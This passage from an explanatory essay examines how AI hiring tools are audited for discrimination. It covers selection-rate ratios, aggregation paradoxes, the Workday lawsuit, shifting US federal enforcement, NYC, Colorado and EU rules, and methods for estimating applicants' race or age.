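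The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. A company that advances three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but advancing one more woman would make the rates equal. A vendor that advances 30 per cent of 100,000 men and 25 per cent of 100,000 women has a ratio of 0.83. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, and 5,000 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. Courts therefore also consider whether a gap is statistically significant.

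Combining different jobs can create a disparity that none of them has separately:

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Job with many openings | 150 of 300 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Job with few openings | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The combined ratio is 0.5, although the rates are equal within each job. Combining jobs can also hide real disparities if some jobs favour one group and some favour the other. This is a serious problem in the Workday case, because more than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. Analysing each job separately would avoid the problem but leave few applicants in each comparison.

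Selection rates also do not show whether a program treats equally qualified people alike. The hospital program would have passed a four-fifths test for race, even though it underestimated how ill Black patients were. In hiring, employers may have no good record of qualifications to compare. Borhani (2025) points out in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* that hiring databases commonly leave out the experience and skills that managers rely on.

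### Federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, had supported Mobley in court, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In autumn 2025, the EEOC began closing its remaining disparate impact complaints, leaving the workers to sue on their own.

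In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue to enforce such rules, so now nobody can bring disparate-impact claims under the department's rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a similar change for lending in November 2025, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed one for housing in January 2026.

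Federal enforcement has receded, but the employment statutes have not been repealed, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims. For this reason, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* tells employers to pay attention to Mobley's case.

The order's main argument is that disparate impact creates a strong presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different results, even if everyone had the same opportunity. On this argument, employers then protect themselves by considering race and balancing their numbers, which is itself discrimination and displaces merit. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is an example of such pressure. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough, and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding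 the results was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed.

Defenders of disparate impact reply that a disparity is only the start of a case, and an employer can keep a test that measures ability to do the job. They add that people who discriminate can hide their motives, and that some barriers arise without any motive to discriminate. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, a group for older Americans, supports disparate impact claims for job applicants in the Workday case. The worry about racial balancing seems a good reason to require careful evidence and to limit what employers may do about a disparity. It seems a weaker reason to stop looking at results, particularly for software, because an encoded bias may leave no other evidence.

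The Justice Department's July 2025 memorandum to organisations that receive federal funding does treat some proxies as unlawful. Under the memorandum, a neutral criterion becomes a problem if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it to favour or disadvantage a group. The memorandum's examples include asking applicants about their "lived experience" and recruiting in particular areas because of their racial make-up. This approach covers only the deliberate use of a criterion as a proxy, so it would not cover the lender's use of district.

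The memorandum could also make encoded bias harder to correct. Suppose a company finds that its software rejects too many Black applicants and adopts a new criterion to reduce the gap. If the company chose the criterion because it correlates with race, the criterion might fit the memorandum's description of an unlawful proxy better than the original bias did. The company would face less legal risk if it could show that the new criterion also predicted job performance better. The memorandum is guidance, and courts need not follow it.

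### Laws that require testing or explanations

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the published ratio might help someone bring a lawsuit. The required audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested most of Mobley's claims.

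In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt.

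Employers face civil penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to find violations. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

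Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original law required companies that used AI for important decisions to take steps against discrimination, whereas its replacement mainly requires notices (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies from January 2027 to software that influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and several other services. A company that turns someone down will have 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision.

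These rights will help someone whose file contains a mistake. They are poorly suited to encoded bias, because every fact in the file may be correct, and a reviewer who sees one application at a time has the same difficulty as the doctors who used the hospital program. The right to correct data does not cover scores and predictions, and the duties to document, notify and review do not include testing results across groups.

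Enforcement may be light at first. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber considers this plan too vague and wants companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final.

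The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Its developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no ratio like four-fifths, but it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

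In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". European data protection authorities objected to the weaker standard. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to widen the permission but keep the strict standard. They also postponed the main duties for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027.

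| | New York City | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bias test required? | Yes, an independent audit every year | No | Yes, developers have to examine their data |
| Which attributes does it cover? | Sex and race | None | Any that could lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Does the public see the results? | A summary | No | No |
| When do the duties apply to hiring software? | Since July 2023 | January 2027 | December 2027 |

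### Auditors need the attribute that the program ignores

An auditor has to know which applicants are older to compare their results with those of younger applicants. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. When a tool has no data on age, its critics may therefore lack the evidence to show that it disadvantages older people.

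In May 2026 the plaintiffs tried to get better data by asking the court to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests and the applicant records that its customers hold. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The tests were confidential because lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant records belonged to the employers under their contracts with Workday, and Workday had no right to demand them. Some employers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.

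Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. Like the enrolment figures at St George's, these reports describe only the people who were selected.

The ruling gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise. Companies may test more willingly if the results stay private, but then outsiders cannot check them. Beeler based her decision partly on the fact that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to submit their tests might weaken the claim to confidentiality.

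Privacy law also makes bias harder to audit. European law generally prohibits organisations from processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation without a specific justification. Age and sex are not on that list, so bias involving them is easier to audit. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, except for mortgages. These restrictions protect people from misuse of the data, but they also deprive auditors of the data they need to find a bias that works through other features.

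A further obstacle is the principle that decision-makers should not sort people by race or sex, sometimes called anti-classification. Whether an audit conflicts with it depends on how the company uses the data. Calculating selection rates by race does not change how anyone is treated. In 1991, Congress banned adding points to applicants' employment test scores because of their race. Choosing a new model because it has a smaller racial gap falls between these two cases. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam, but said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. That is a reason to audit software before using it on real applicants.

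### Guessing who belongs to which group

If nobody has recorded race, an auditor can estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighbourhood. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, multiplying the even odds from the surname by four gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black.

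Such estimates are wrong about many individuals, and the errors do not necessarily cancel out when an auditor compares groups. The lender, for example, approves everyone in North, 400 members of group A and 100 of group B, and no one in South, so the true approval rates are 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. An auditor who assigns each person to the likelier group will count everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. The auditor would then see approval rates of 100 per cent and zero, a gap of 100 points instead of 60.

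The auditor could instead count each person in North as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B, and do the reverse in South. That gives the correct rates here, because the lender treats everyone in a district alike. But suppose a prejudiced manager approves only the members of A in North. The true approval rates are then 80 per cent for A and zero for B. The auditor counts the 400 approved people as 320 members of A and 80 of B. With 500 people in each group, that gives estimated rates of 64 and 16 per cent, a gap of 48 points when the real gap is 80.

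Age is often easier to estimate from a graduation date, since most people graduate at about the same age, but this would misclassify people who studied later in life. There is usually no similar clue to disability. Estimating these attributes does not avoid the legal restrictions either. New York City does not accept inferred race or sex in its audits, and the EU's highest court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive attribute can have the same protection as the attribute itself.

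Asking applicants directly is more accurate, if they are willing to answer. The employer could give the answers to an independent auditor and keep them from recruiters and the screening software. Some people will decline, perhaps because they fear discrimination, and those who answer may not be typical. The auditor can check whether the software rejects a higher share of those who decline than of those who answer, which would suggest that the audit is missing part of the problem.
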